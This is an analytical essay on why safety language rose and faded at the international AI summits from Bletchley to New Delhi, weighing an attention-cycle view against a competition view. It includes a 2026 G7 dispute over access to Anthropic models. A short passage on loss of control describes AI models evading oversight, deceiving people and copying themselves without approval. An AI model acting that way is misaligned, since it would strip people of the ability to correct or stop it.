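# How safety framing rises and fades in international technology agendas

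## Safety framing and the AI summits since 2023

The artificial intelligence (AI) summits are international meetings where governments, companies and researchers discuss how to handle the technology. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which warns that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". India held the fourth, the AI Impact Summit (2026), in New Delhi in February 2026. Its declaration is mostly about growth, skills and access to AI, and does not contain the word "safety".

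The two texts have quite different emphases, but they overlap. The Bletchley Declaration begins with AI's "enormous global opportunities" before turning to its dangers, and the New Delhi text keeps a short passage on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI". New members alone cannot explain the change in emphasis, because 26 of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, all but Nigeria and Türkiye, are also listed as endorsers of the New Delhi text, issued 27 months later.

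Why does official language about a technology swing like this? And does the swing affect anything beyond language, particularly funding for safety research and the institutions that governments set up while they were worried?

### Framing and agendas

In his 1993 article *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm*, Robert Entman, an American scholar of political communication, described framing as presenting an issue so that some features stand out. He argued that people who frame an issue do up to four things: define a problem, say what causes it, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. They do this largely by dwelling on some facts and leaving others out, so a speaker can frame an issue without saying anything false.

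Government texts on AI mostly use one of three framings, and the same fact can support any of them. Suppose a new AI model can find software flaws that human engineers have missed. Safety framing presents a technology mainly as a source of harm that people must understand and limit: "This model may damage systems its makers never meant it to touch, so independent testers should examine it before release." Opportunity framing presents it mainly as a source of growth, access or national strength: "This model will make software cheaper and more reliable, so governments should help more countries use it." Security framing presents the dangers mainly as threats from hostile states, criminals or attackers: "Foreign spies will use models like this to break into power grids, so the government must stay ahead of them."

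Safety and security both concern danger, but they differ over where it comes from. The governments at Bletchley named both "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control". An official who thinks in terms of security will watch for misuse but may overlook accidents, and research into why models do things that nobody intended may then lose its obvious sponsor. In February 2025, for example, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Laura Caroli noted the change in *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington.

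An agenda is the set of problems that officials give serious attention to at a given time. An issue can stay on the agenda while its framing changes. After 2023, governments kept holding AI summits, and the summits grew, but the safety framing faded.

### Existential risk, frontier AI and loss of control

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, for example under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A catastrophe need not be that severe. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one, because the survivors could rebuild. The governments at Bletchley used the word "catastrophic" in their declaration, but not "existential" or "extinction", although much of the public argument about AI in 2023 was about extinction.

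Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" separates them from programs with a single job, such as reading X-rays, although the Bletchley governments also included some narrow systems that could cause harm. They set the threshold at models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". That threshold rises as models improve, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it in 2026. Only a few companies in a few countries build such models, and most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, so the term suits a small meeting better than a large one.

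Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. The usual account starts with training, where developers reward a model for behaviour that looks right to them but cannot fully inspect what it has learned. If the result differs from what they meant, and the model can carry out long tasks by itself, it may pursue an aim that nobody chose. People lose control if the model can also get around their attempts to correct it or switch it off.

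Ministers at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, said a model might evade human oversight by circumventing safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human approval. They also called for more data on such risks in their statement, which is reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A loss of control could be small and local, and most conceivable cases would fall far short of an existential catastrophe. People who worry about existential risk from AI still treat loss of control as one of the main routes to such a catastrophe, because it does not require anyone to want the outcome.

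### The five summits

Each host has chosen its own title for its summit. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes a shift from "safety" to "action" to "impact". Switzerland will hold the next summit in June 2027 on the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to BAKOM, the Swiss communications office (*Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates is due to follow in 2028 (Digital Watch, *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*, 2026).

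| Official title and place | Host | Date | Approximate attendance | Endorsing states | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | 1–2 November 2023 | 100 people | 28 and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Bletchley Declaration; plan for an international scientific report on AI risks |
| AI Seoul Summit | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | 21–22 May 2024 | Officials from 19 countries; leaders met online | 10 and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers) | Seoul Declaration and Ministerial Statement; voluntary safety commitments by AI companies |
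| AI Action Summit, Paris | France, with India | 10–11 February 2025 | More than 1,000 people | About 60, without the United States and the United Kingdom | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; French investment pledges of over €109 billion |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | India | 16–20 February 2026 | 600,000 recorded visitors | 86 at first, 89 within days, plus two organisations | New Delhi Declaration; several voluntary initiatives on access, skills and science |
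| Geneva AI Summit | Switzerland | 21–22 June 2027 | Not yet held | Not yet held | Not yet held |

The summits' attendance figures are not comparable, because Britain capped its meeting at 100 invited people while India opened its summit to the public. Figures for New Delhi alone vary widely. Alanoca and Okolo give 600,000 recorded participants, while Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) put attendance at "tens of thousands". For Seoul, the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* reported representatives of 19 countries, fewer than the 27 whose ministers backed the statement.

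Signatory counts for the last two summits need similar care. For Paris, The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) gave the lowest count, CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64 signatories, including the Vatican and the African Union Commission. Some of the difference probably comes from counting organisations as well as states. The New Delhi figure changed because governments kept joining. Daily Sabah reported 86 countries and two international organisations on the day of publication, and three days later IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) added Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala. The copy of the declaration on an Indian embassy's website lists 87 countries, including Bangladesh but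 not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it seems to date from between those two reports.

The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris statement, though China did, and their absence matters more than any of these discrepancies. According to CSIS, the American and British governments had very different reasons. A British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on harder questions of national security. American officials reportedly disliked its stress on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Neither objection amounts to a protest against the loss of safety language, though the British one comes closer. Both governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later.

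### What a declaration can and cannot do

A summit declaration is a joint political statement that diplomats negotiate and governments endorse. A treaty binds a state because the state has consented to be bound in law, often through a vote in its parliament. Governments give no such consent when they endorse a declaration, so no court can enforce it and a government that ignores it breaks no law. The verbs in the declarations reflect this status. At Bletchley, the governments "resolve" to cooperate. In New Delhi, they mostly "take note of" or "recognize" projects labeled "voluntary", and Daily Sabah found no concrete commitments in the text.

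The summit declarations record what governments were willing to say in front of other governments, so they are good evidence about framing but weak evidence about policy.

The early summits still produced some results. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the British government listed among the results of Bletchley a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the launch of what it described as the world's first AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) gives much of the credit to the summits' regular schedule. In Seoul, for example, governments persuaded AI companies to promise that they would present risk management plans by the Paris summit. This assessment comes partly from insiders, since Bengio is one of the paper's thirty authors and the scientific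 report is among the successes it lists.

CSIS found that many of the companies had kept the promise, but that none presented its plan at the Paris summit. They showed new products instead.

### Three explanations

Safety language partly returned in the autumn of 2026, when the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that at the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, while Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Any explanation therefore has to account for this partial return as well as the earlier rise and fall.

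One possible explanation for the fading is that public attention follows a cycle. The public becomes alarmed about a problem, discovers that solving it would be expensive or slow, and loses interest until a new event revives the alarm. If so, safety framing should fade even when neither the technology nor the rivalry between states has changed, and return after visible accidents.

Another possible explanation is that competition between countries drives the framing. Governments are willing to talk about danger while they feel secure in their position, but switch to growth and national strength when a rival seems to be catching up. If so, the switch should come soon after news about rivals and be sharpest in the countries that are competing for the lead.

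Another possible explanation is that the first safety agenda was too narrow. A small group of mostly rich countries built it around frontier AI, and as more governments joined, they brought their own problems, such as jobs, energy and access to computing power. If so, the change after Bletchley was at least partly a correction, and the texts should show other concerns being added to the frontier risks.

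The three accounts are compatible, and each may be right about a different period. The wording of the declarations is the natural place to start testing them, but a change in tone may reflect little more than a change of host. Velasco and colleagues point out that the series depends heavily on its hosts, and that the early hosts had expertise in advanced AI safety that later ones might lack. National AI strategies offer a check, because each government writes its own. The order of events around the shift away from safety framing in 2025 and its return in 2026 offers another, since a cause has to come before its effect.

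Genetic engineering and nanotechnology are older cases to compare with AI. Scientists halted some genetic engineering experiments in 1974, and thirty years later people worried that tiny self-copying machines might consume the living world. Both alarms faded long enough ago to trace what happened to the rules and research they prompted. For AI, the corresponding evidence is in the budgets, staff and mandates of the safety institutes.

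## The view that attention follows a cycle

In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs published *Up and Down with Ecology*, an article on why Americans had suddenly begun to worry about pollution and how long the worry would last. He described an "issue-attention cycle", in which the public rarely focuses on one domestic problem for long, even if it is important and unsolved. If attention to AI has followed this cycle, governments could stop talking about catastrophe because they, and the voters and journalists they listen to, have lost interest, even if they still think the danger is as great.

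### Downs's five stages

Downs thought that the stages vary in length but almost always come in the same order:

1. Pre-problem stage. A harmful condition exists and some experts worry about it, but most people do not notice.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Something dramatic, such as a series of riots, alarms the public. People also become confident that society can fix the problem fairly soon.
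3. Realizing the cost of significant progress. People gradually learn that a remedy would take a great deal of money and real sacrifices from large groups.
4. Gradual decline of intense public interest. People become discouraged, threatened or bored, and a newer problem draws them away.
5. Post-problem stage. The issue enters a "twilight realm" of lesser attention with occasional revivals. Programmes from the years of alarm usually survive.

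Downs believed that public attention turns when people realise what solving a problem would require of them. In his view, the arrangements behind most serious social problems also benefit some people, often millions. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, but they also let people live and work where they like. Once drivers realise that cleaner air might require them to drive less, they have a reason to avoid the subject. A cheap technical fix would spare them the choice, and Downs thought Americans initially assume that nearly every problem has one.

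Downs did not expect every problem to go through the cycle. The likely candidates meet three conditions. They hurt a minority, usually less than 15 per cent of the population; a majority or a powerful minority gains from the arrangements that cause the harm; and they are dull, or have become so. AI fits the second condition well, since users and investors want the systems that worry safety researchers. It fits the first less neatly, because a loss of control could hurt everyone but has hurt hardly anyone so far, so few people have a daily reason to keep the issue alive. AI does not fit the third condition, because it has not become dull.

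### Why attention runs out

Downs said little about how newer problems push old ones aside. The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk made that competition central to *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), which treats public attention as a scarce resource. Newspapers, legislatures and other public arenas each have a limited "carrying capacity", because a front page has room for only a few stories and a committee has only so many hours. The arenas also influence one another, as when a hearing leads to news coverage and the coverage leads to another hearing. A problem needs sustained drama to keep its place. Hudson's *Celebrity status* quotes a summary of the resulting hierarchy, in which a few problems become celebrities, professionals and activists keep a larger number alive, and most stay on the margins.

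A summit declaration has room for few topics, so safety could lose its place there because diplomats needed the space for jobs, energy and skills, even if no one disputed the risk. Success can also end news coverage of an issue. The political scientist Danny Hayes, quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012), observed that journalists find it hard to build a compelling narrative around consensus. At Bletchley the United States and China endorsed the same text, a diplomatic achievement that left reporters with little conflict to follow.

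John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), asked why governments act at some moments and not at others. He described three streams that mostly run separately: the problems that officials notice, the proposals that specialists have prepared, and politics, meaning elections, public mood and changes of personnel. A policy window opens when the three come together, and it usually closes soon. Officials may feel they have dealt with the problem, or the people who cared about it may leave office. The three came together in Britain in 2023, when the public was alarmed about AI, researchers had proposals for testing advanced models, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted his country to lead on AI safety, so an institute that would have had no chance in 2021 could open within months.

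Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), explained why such moments are rare. For long periods, a small circle of officials and specialists manages an issue, shares an understanding of it, and absorbs pressure for change. Then outsiders start to see the issue differently, attention attracts more attention, and policy changes abruptly. They named this account punctuated equilibrium. Their *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* describes American policy as both stable and liable to dramatic change. For AI, unlike Downs's account, punctuated equilibrium implies that even a short burst of attention may matter a great deal if it changes who is in charge of the issue.

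Thomas Birkland studied the events that set off such bursts. In *After Disaster* (1997), he defined a focusing event as sudden, uncommon, and either harmful or a warning of greater harm. The public and officials learn of it at about the same time, so officials cannot prepare a reassuring account in advance. But an event has less effect if no organised group is ready to use it. Scientists had warned about global warming for years, so they had an explanation ready when the American heat and drought of 1988 made warming a prominent public issue.

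### From ChatGPT to New Delhi

AI's first year as a public issue looks a lot like Downs's second stage. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but online news coverage really picked up only in January and February 2023, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The Decoder, a technology news site, cited the Review's analysis in reporting that coverage peaked on 7 and 8 February, around the time of Microsoft's Bing announcement, and then stayed more than twice as high as before.

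That first wave was largely about products. Alarm grew in the spring, after OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4 on 14 March. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training frontier models. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, left Google in early May to warn about its dangers. On 30 May, researchers and company heads signed a public statement on the risk of extinction.

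Governments followed, and *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) describes an "enormous increase" during 2023 in federal, state and local government attention to AI regulation. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) notes that President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. CSIS judged in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that the summit brought long-term risks to the forefront of the safety discussion. Governments also showed some of the euphoria Downs describes, founding institutes to test frontier models before anyone had a reliable way to make such models safe.

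Discussion then turned to cost. In March 2024 the French government's AI commission argued that France and Europe could face economic decline without much more investment in AI. One World Trust, a British charity, feared that this view would sideline safety at the Paris summit. In July 2025 the American government's AI Action Plan cautioned against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage", a warning that *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes and disputes.

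The evidence only partly fits stage three. In Downs's account, the public learns that a remedy is expensive, whereas these governments mostly predicted that one would be. The argument also came more from officials and companies than from disappointed voters. A government that fears falling behind a rival would say much the same things, so this evidence cannot distinguish fatigue from competition.

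The decline is easy to see at the summits. Igor Szpotakowski, an AI law researcher, told Fast Company Middle East that the Seoul summit was "more technical and low-key". After the Paris summit, academics published a commentary titled *Nobody wants to talk about AI safety*. A year later, the New Delhi Declaration did not use the word "safety".

Concern about safety faded, but interest in AI as a whole stayed high. Alarm had never dominated the news either. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies that found a strong increase in coverage, with "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Risk was still a common subject. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Sweden, cites research on English-language Western media in which 47 per cent of AI-centred articles explicitly addressed risks. Perhaps the economic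 and risk framings coexisted throughout, and officials changed which one they adopted. Official attention would then have followed a cycle, while public attention followed a weaker one or none.

The AI case differs from Downs's account in two other ways. He expected a problem to be worse before the public noticed it than afterwards, but AI models became more capable after 2023, and the potential for harm probably grew with them. He also wrote about one country's domestic problems, whereas diplomats write summit texts and may respond to a host's wishes long before they respond to public boredom.

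### What the view predicts

If attention follows a cycle, official concern should fade even when the danger has not. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe directly, but the main reason for worrying in 2023, that developers cannot fully inspect or control what their models learn, still applied in 2025. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, complained that the summit "pivoted to boosterism" while the risks and uncertainty remained. This is evidence against the idea that governments relaxed because they had solved the problem.

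If attention follows a cycle, concern should also return after a shock. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* advised safety advocates to accept the ups and downs of political interest and prepare for the next rise, which an AI incident might cause. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* argued in March 2026 that rapid progress towards global governance might become politically feasible only in a crisis. The AI incidents of that year came before the United States and China agreed to talk, though the order alone does not show that they caused the agreement. The cycle view differs from what many people in AI policy expected. Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, describes and doubts the "received wisdom" that AI would become steadily more prominent in politics as it affected more of people's lives.

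Interest in a faded problem may revive under another name. Downs allowed that parts of the old problem could become attached to whichever problem had replaced it. Britain's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, looks like an example.

Finally, institutions founded near the peak of attention should outlast it. DeLeon (1977), in *A theory of termination in the policy process*, gave six reasons why government bodies live so long and called ending one emotionally unpalatable and politically difficult. For instance, staff and clients organise against closure, and the law may protect the body. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that Britain, Canada and the United States still had safety institutes in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, but warned that the American one might close.

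An agency can outlast public attention to its issue and still be short-lived. Downs's example of a surviving agency was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty and still existed in 1972, although poverty had faded as a public issue. Congress replaced it with a smaller agency in 1975 and abolished that one in 1981.

### Peters and Hogwood's test

Downs relied on his own impressions rather than counts. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the pattern in changes to the structure of the US federal government. They used the *United States Government Manual* to record all 2,071 changes from March 1933 to July 1982, and sorted them by policy area, decade and type: a new organisation, the replacement of an old one, or a closure without replacement. They preferred organisations to budgets because creating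 or replacing an agency usually takes an explicit decision, while spending can rise without one as more people qualify for a benefit.

Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. That decade's share of changes ranged from 29 per cent for natural resources to 67 per cent for the environment. Agriculture peaked in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s, welfare in the 1960s and energy in the 1970s. After a surge of new organisations, governments mostly replaced what they had built. In commerce, replacements rose from 38 per cent of changes in the 1930s to 76 per cent in the 1940s.

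Peters and Hogwood also compared these peaks with 79 Gallup polls asking Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, organisational change peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked in the following decade. Welfare was the only area where organisational change peaked before public concern.

Their finding that activity stays higher after a peak than before it is the one most relevant to AI, and it is weaker than it looks. They reported that activity was 66 per cent greater on average in five policy areas. But their "1930s" cover less than seven years and their "1970s" more than twelve. Dividing their counts by the years covered gives a less uniform picture:

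| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per year before the peak decade | Changes per year after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transportation | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |

The annual rate fell in transportation, which was one of their five areas, and in housing, which was not one of them even though it peaked in the 1940s. The New Deal made the years before 1940 unusually busy, so they are a difficult baseline. Still, the data support a lasting rise in only some areas of policy.

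The test also gives little information about how fast the cycle moves. ChatGPT's release and the New Delhi summit were 39 months apart, so the whole period would fit within a single decade, the unit Peters and Hogwood used. They added that an issue driven by real crises may not follow the usual course, since people could hardly stop paying attention to the Second World War because they were tired of it. If AI starts to cause frequent serious accidents, it may become such an issue.

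### Does the cycle fit everything?

Critics can object that almost any history fits five stages of no fixed length. If concern about AI stays high, the second stage is not over; if it falls, the fourth has begun; and if it returns, the fifth allows for revivals. A problem that never fades need not count against the theory either. Peters and Hogwood pointed out that Downs applied the cycle to "most key domestic problems" in one place but wrote elsewhere that not all major problems go through it.

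The theory also does not predict when attention will rise or fall. In April 1995 the environmental scientist Donella Meadows complained that journalists had declared the environment a dead issue, and predicted that it would "be hot again". Meadows (1995) was right, but her forecast had no date, so it could not have helped a minister decide whether to fund an institute for five years.

The best reply is that the cycle rules out some sequences of events, even though it cannot predict their timing. It would count against the cycle if governments had lost interest before anyone raised the cost of acting, or only once the danger had clearly shrunk. It would also count against it if attention fell all the way back to its level before 2022 and the new institutes closed. So far AI fits the cycle on the first two points, but only narrowly, because talk of cost is so hard to separate from talk of competition.

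The cycle is perhaps most useful as a baseline. People get bored everywhere, including in countries with no frontier AI company to protect. If safety language faded about as much in those countries as in the United States, China and France, boredom might be enough to explain the decline. A much steeper decline in the countries competing for the lead would need another cause.

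## The view that framing follows competition

According to the competition view, governments adopt whichever framing suits their economic and strategic position. They may even warn of danger if doing so does little harm to that position or gives them influence. Officials may sincerely believe in the framing they adopt. A minister whose job is to attract data centres hears mostly from people who want to build them, and may come to think the risks were exaggerated.

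### From expected gains to summit titles

When a technology earns little, warnings that might slow it down put little money at risk. As the expected gains grow, a slowdown would mean giving up more. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, indicated the sums involved when he said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure that year.

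Firms and ministries then organise to pursue the gains. After the Paris summit, Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the move away from safety as a "much-needed paradigm shift". The US Export-Import Bank, the International Development Finance Corporation and other American agencies started programmes to help developing countries buy American AI. The officials who run them succeed when exports rise. Safety work has fewer natural supporters, because people don't know when testing has saved them from an accident.

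When countries compete over a technology, caution comes to look like falling behind. If a safety test delays a new model by three months, a country with no competitor loses three months of use, but a country whose rival is three months behind may lose its lead. The possible loss from testing is greater, although the danger has not changed. Believing that a rival is making progress can have the same effect, even when the belief is wrong. In the late 1950s, American politicians demanded more missiles to close a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, although the United States was ahead.

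These domestic pressures reach international texts through summits, because the host chooses the title, sets the main themes and sends most of the invitations. Velasco and colleagues noted that France added tracks on subjects such as the future of work, and warned that such a wide scope could shift the focus from frontier developers to a much larger group of technology companies. They wanted the previous, current and next hosts to plan the agenda together, with each host keeping the final say over its own summit's results. Other countries can also gain influence through what they offer. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a Washington think tank, expects those who arrive with computing power, training programmes or financing to set the agenda.

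### The opportunity case in its advocates' terms

US Vice President JD Vance began his speech in Paris in February 2025 by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. According to the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he argued that AI would make workers more productive without replacing them, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

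Vance also argued that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents". A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over billions of dollars in revenue, while a start-up may have no revenue. He gave the example of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, saying that smaller firms faced endless compliance costs or the risk of massive fines, and that some had blocked European users.

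This argument is stronger against broad rules than against rules for frontier AI. The GDPR covers almost any company that handles Europeans' personal data, but few start-ups can afford to train a frontier model, and a government can exempt small companies from frontier rules. Those rules could still entrench the largest companies if they stopped developers from openly releasing models that smaller firms build on.

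Vance was open about national advantage, saying that the United States led in AI and that his administration "plans to keep it that way", with the most powerful systems built in America on American chips. The Washington Times (2025) quoted his best-known line: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety."

President Emmanuel Macron said in Paris that France had started late but could catch up. As the German broadcaster DW reported, he promised a "Notre Dame de Paris strategy", named after the cathedral that France had rebuilt within five years of the 2019 fire. He meant a clear timeline, simpler procedures and one person in charge. He urged his audience to choose Europe for their business, and repeatedly mentioned the planned €109 billion of investment in France. The News International's *Macron beats French investment drum ahead of AI summit* reported that the money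 was to come from the United Arab Emirates, American and Canadian funds, and French companies, and compared the announcements to his annual "Choose France" conference for investors.

Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) reported that the French organisers hoped the summit would boost investment in Europe's AI sector. This is unusually direct evidence for the competition view, since analysts normally have to guess at a host's motives. Macron denied that he was only promoting France, and French Tech Journal's *President Macron* quoted him as calling the summit "a wake-up call for our European strategy".

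A year later, in New Delhi, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that governance must be local to serve the needs of particular people, and that centralised control in the name of safety made tyranny more likely. He also said that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" entrenched incumbents and kept developing countries from participating fully in the AI economy. He feared that people would abandon AI as they had abandoned nuclear power, which he described as a foundation for abundance. A clinic with too few doctors, for example, may lose a great deal by waiting for AI while governments debate a danger that never arrives.

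Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* pointed out that Kratsios also called regulatory frameworks a necessity. He named public trust as one of the two main limits on AI adoption in the United States. That complicates his comparison with nuclear power, because the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did much to turn the public against it. A serious AI accident might therefore reduce growth more than precautions would.

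Kratsios's speech also promoted American exports. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented the rejection of global governance together with the export offer. Kratsios told other governments that sovereignty meant owning and using the best technology without having to build all of it, and said of American companies, "They build it; it's yours." This advice may serve India as well as American exporters, which makes the motive hard to identify but does not make the argument wrong.

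### Analysts who look for the interest

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, separates the risks of talking about a race from those of running or winning one. The talk alone can make people treat foreign researchers as threats and stop discussing safety with them. A real race also rewards developers who cut corners and makes conflict more likely, and winning it could concentrate power in the winner's hands. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed that people describe AI as a shared effort for the common good.

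Their analysis implies that framing can cause competition as well as follow it. When one government announces that it must win, other governments have a reason to speed up, and their haste then seems to prove the first government right. If so, analysts may struggle to tell whether the framing or the competition came first.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, described each summit as a struggle between the host's political aims and the industry's. India, for instance, wanted to lead the Global South and offer an alternative to the American and Chinese approaches, but it depended on American companies for infrastructure. According to the institute, India could therefore talk about access and new uses of AI while avoiding the question of who controls the computing power. In Paris, the official theme was public-interest AI, but news coverage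 came to focus on Macron's boasts about French companies.

The institute was just as suspicious of the safety framing. It argued that the voluntary promises companies made in Seoul could create an illusion of progress while business continued as usual. Explanations based on interest should apply equally to safety framing, because a company may also gain from safety language if it wins trust or wards off stricter laws.

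Companies are suspected of influencing the summits, but the evidence is limited. The AI Now Institute noted that hosts had consistently reserved the second day for closed meetings between governments and industry, with very few people from civil society. Velasco and colleagues proposed including leading AI companies in the summits' core track. Two of the thirty authors worked at Google DeepMind, though not every author necessarily agreed with each proposal. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, 15 of whom named agenda-setting as a way for industry to influence policy, but the study dealt with American policy and recorded opinions. Access to the summits gives companies an opportunity to shape a declaration, but it does not prove that they changed the text.

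### Evian and the "trusted partners"

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. Three days earlier, in *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift* (Scott, 2026), the journalist Mark Scott expected them to focus on AI's economic benefits and weaken any language on governance.

That same day, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order, a Commerce Department letter, covered all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

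The government cited national security without giving details, but there was a plausible danger. Mythos finds flaws in computer code, which helps defenders to repair their systems and attackers to break into them. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reported experts' fears that it could make attacks on banks much more powerful. Washington responded by sorting users by nationality, regardless of what they intended to do or how well they could protect the model. It could instead have asked how to make such a model safe to release and who should test it.

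The allies mainly responded by asking for access. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI", as ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) reported. Macron wanted wider access to Mythos so that Europeans could protect their infrastructure. Delegates at the summit discussed exempting a few "trusted partners", either countries or companies, from the ban. These partners could then use the models to build stronger defences against rivals such as China, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

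Concern about what a model could do turned into a negotiation over access to it. Because the ban made access scarce, exemptions were valuable, and the American government could attach conditions to them. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* compared the arrangement to American controls on advanced chips and argued that it would divide the West into ranks, with some allies receiving more access than others.

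Over lunch with the leaders on the final day, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested an American-led alliance to set rules for AI, though Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reported no binding outcome. Al Majalla wrote that the companies might understand the risks better than anyone, but that they could also handle complex rules more easily than smaller competitors. Vance had used much the same point in Paris to argue against safety rules in general.

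Macron listed nine joint statements at his closing press conference, and none was about AI alone. The G7's *Leaders statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) includes a passage on frontier models and assigns work on the subject to finance ministers and central bank governors. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), the president said that governments must keep frontier models from "falling into the hands of authoritarian regimes", but that democracies had to cooperate to do so. This security framing leaves out loss of control, which would be dangerous even if only democracies had the models.

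Besides addressing access, the leaders at Evian agreed to share data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). This is ordinary safety work, and it could help even if the countries did not trust each other.

The American government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). This offers a small test, because if the allies had cared only about access, their interest in joint safety work should have fallen once they got it back. But in September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was still talking to other governments about an AI safety organisation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*).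 The G7's digital ministers discussed AI security on 20 October, and a high-level expert group was among the options (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*). The allies may have feared another ban and wanted a say in the next decision, and they may also have been worried about the models.

The simplest version of the competition view does not easily explain the American order. The order cut off an American company's customers four months after Kratsios had promised other countries AI "under your control", and gave them a good reason to buy elsewhere. A government that cared only about exports would be unlikely to do this. Strategic and commercial interests can conflict, and the view is incomplete without an account of which will prevail.

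### When rivals discuss danger

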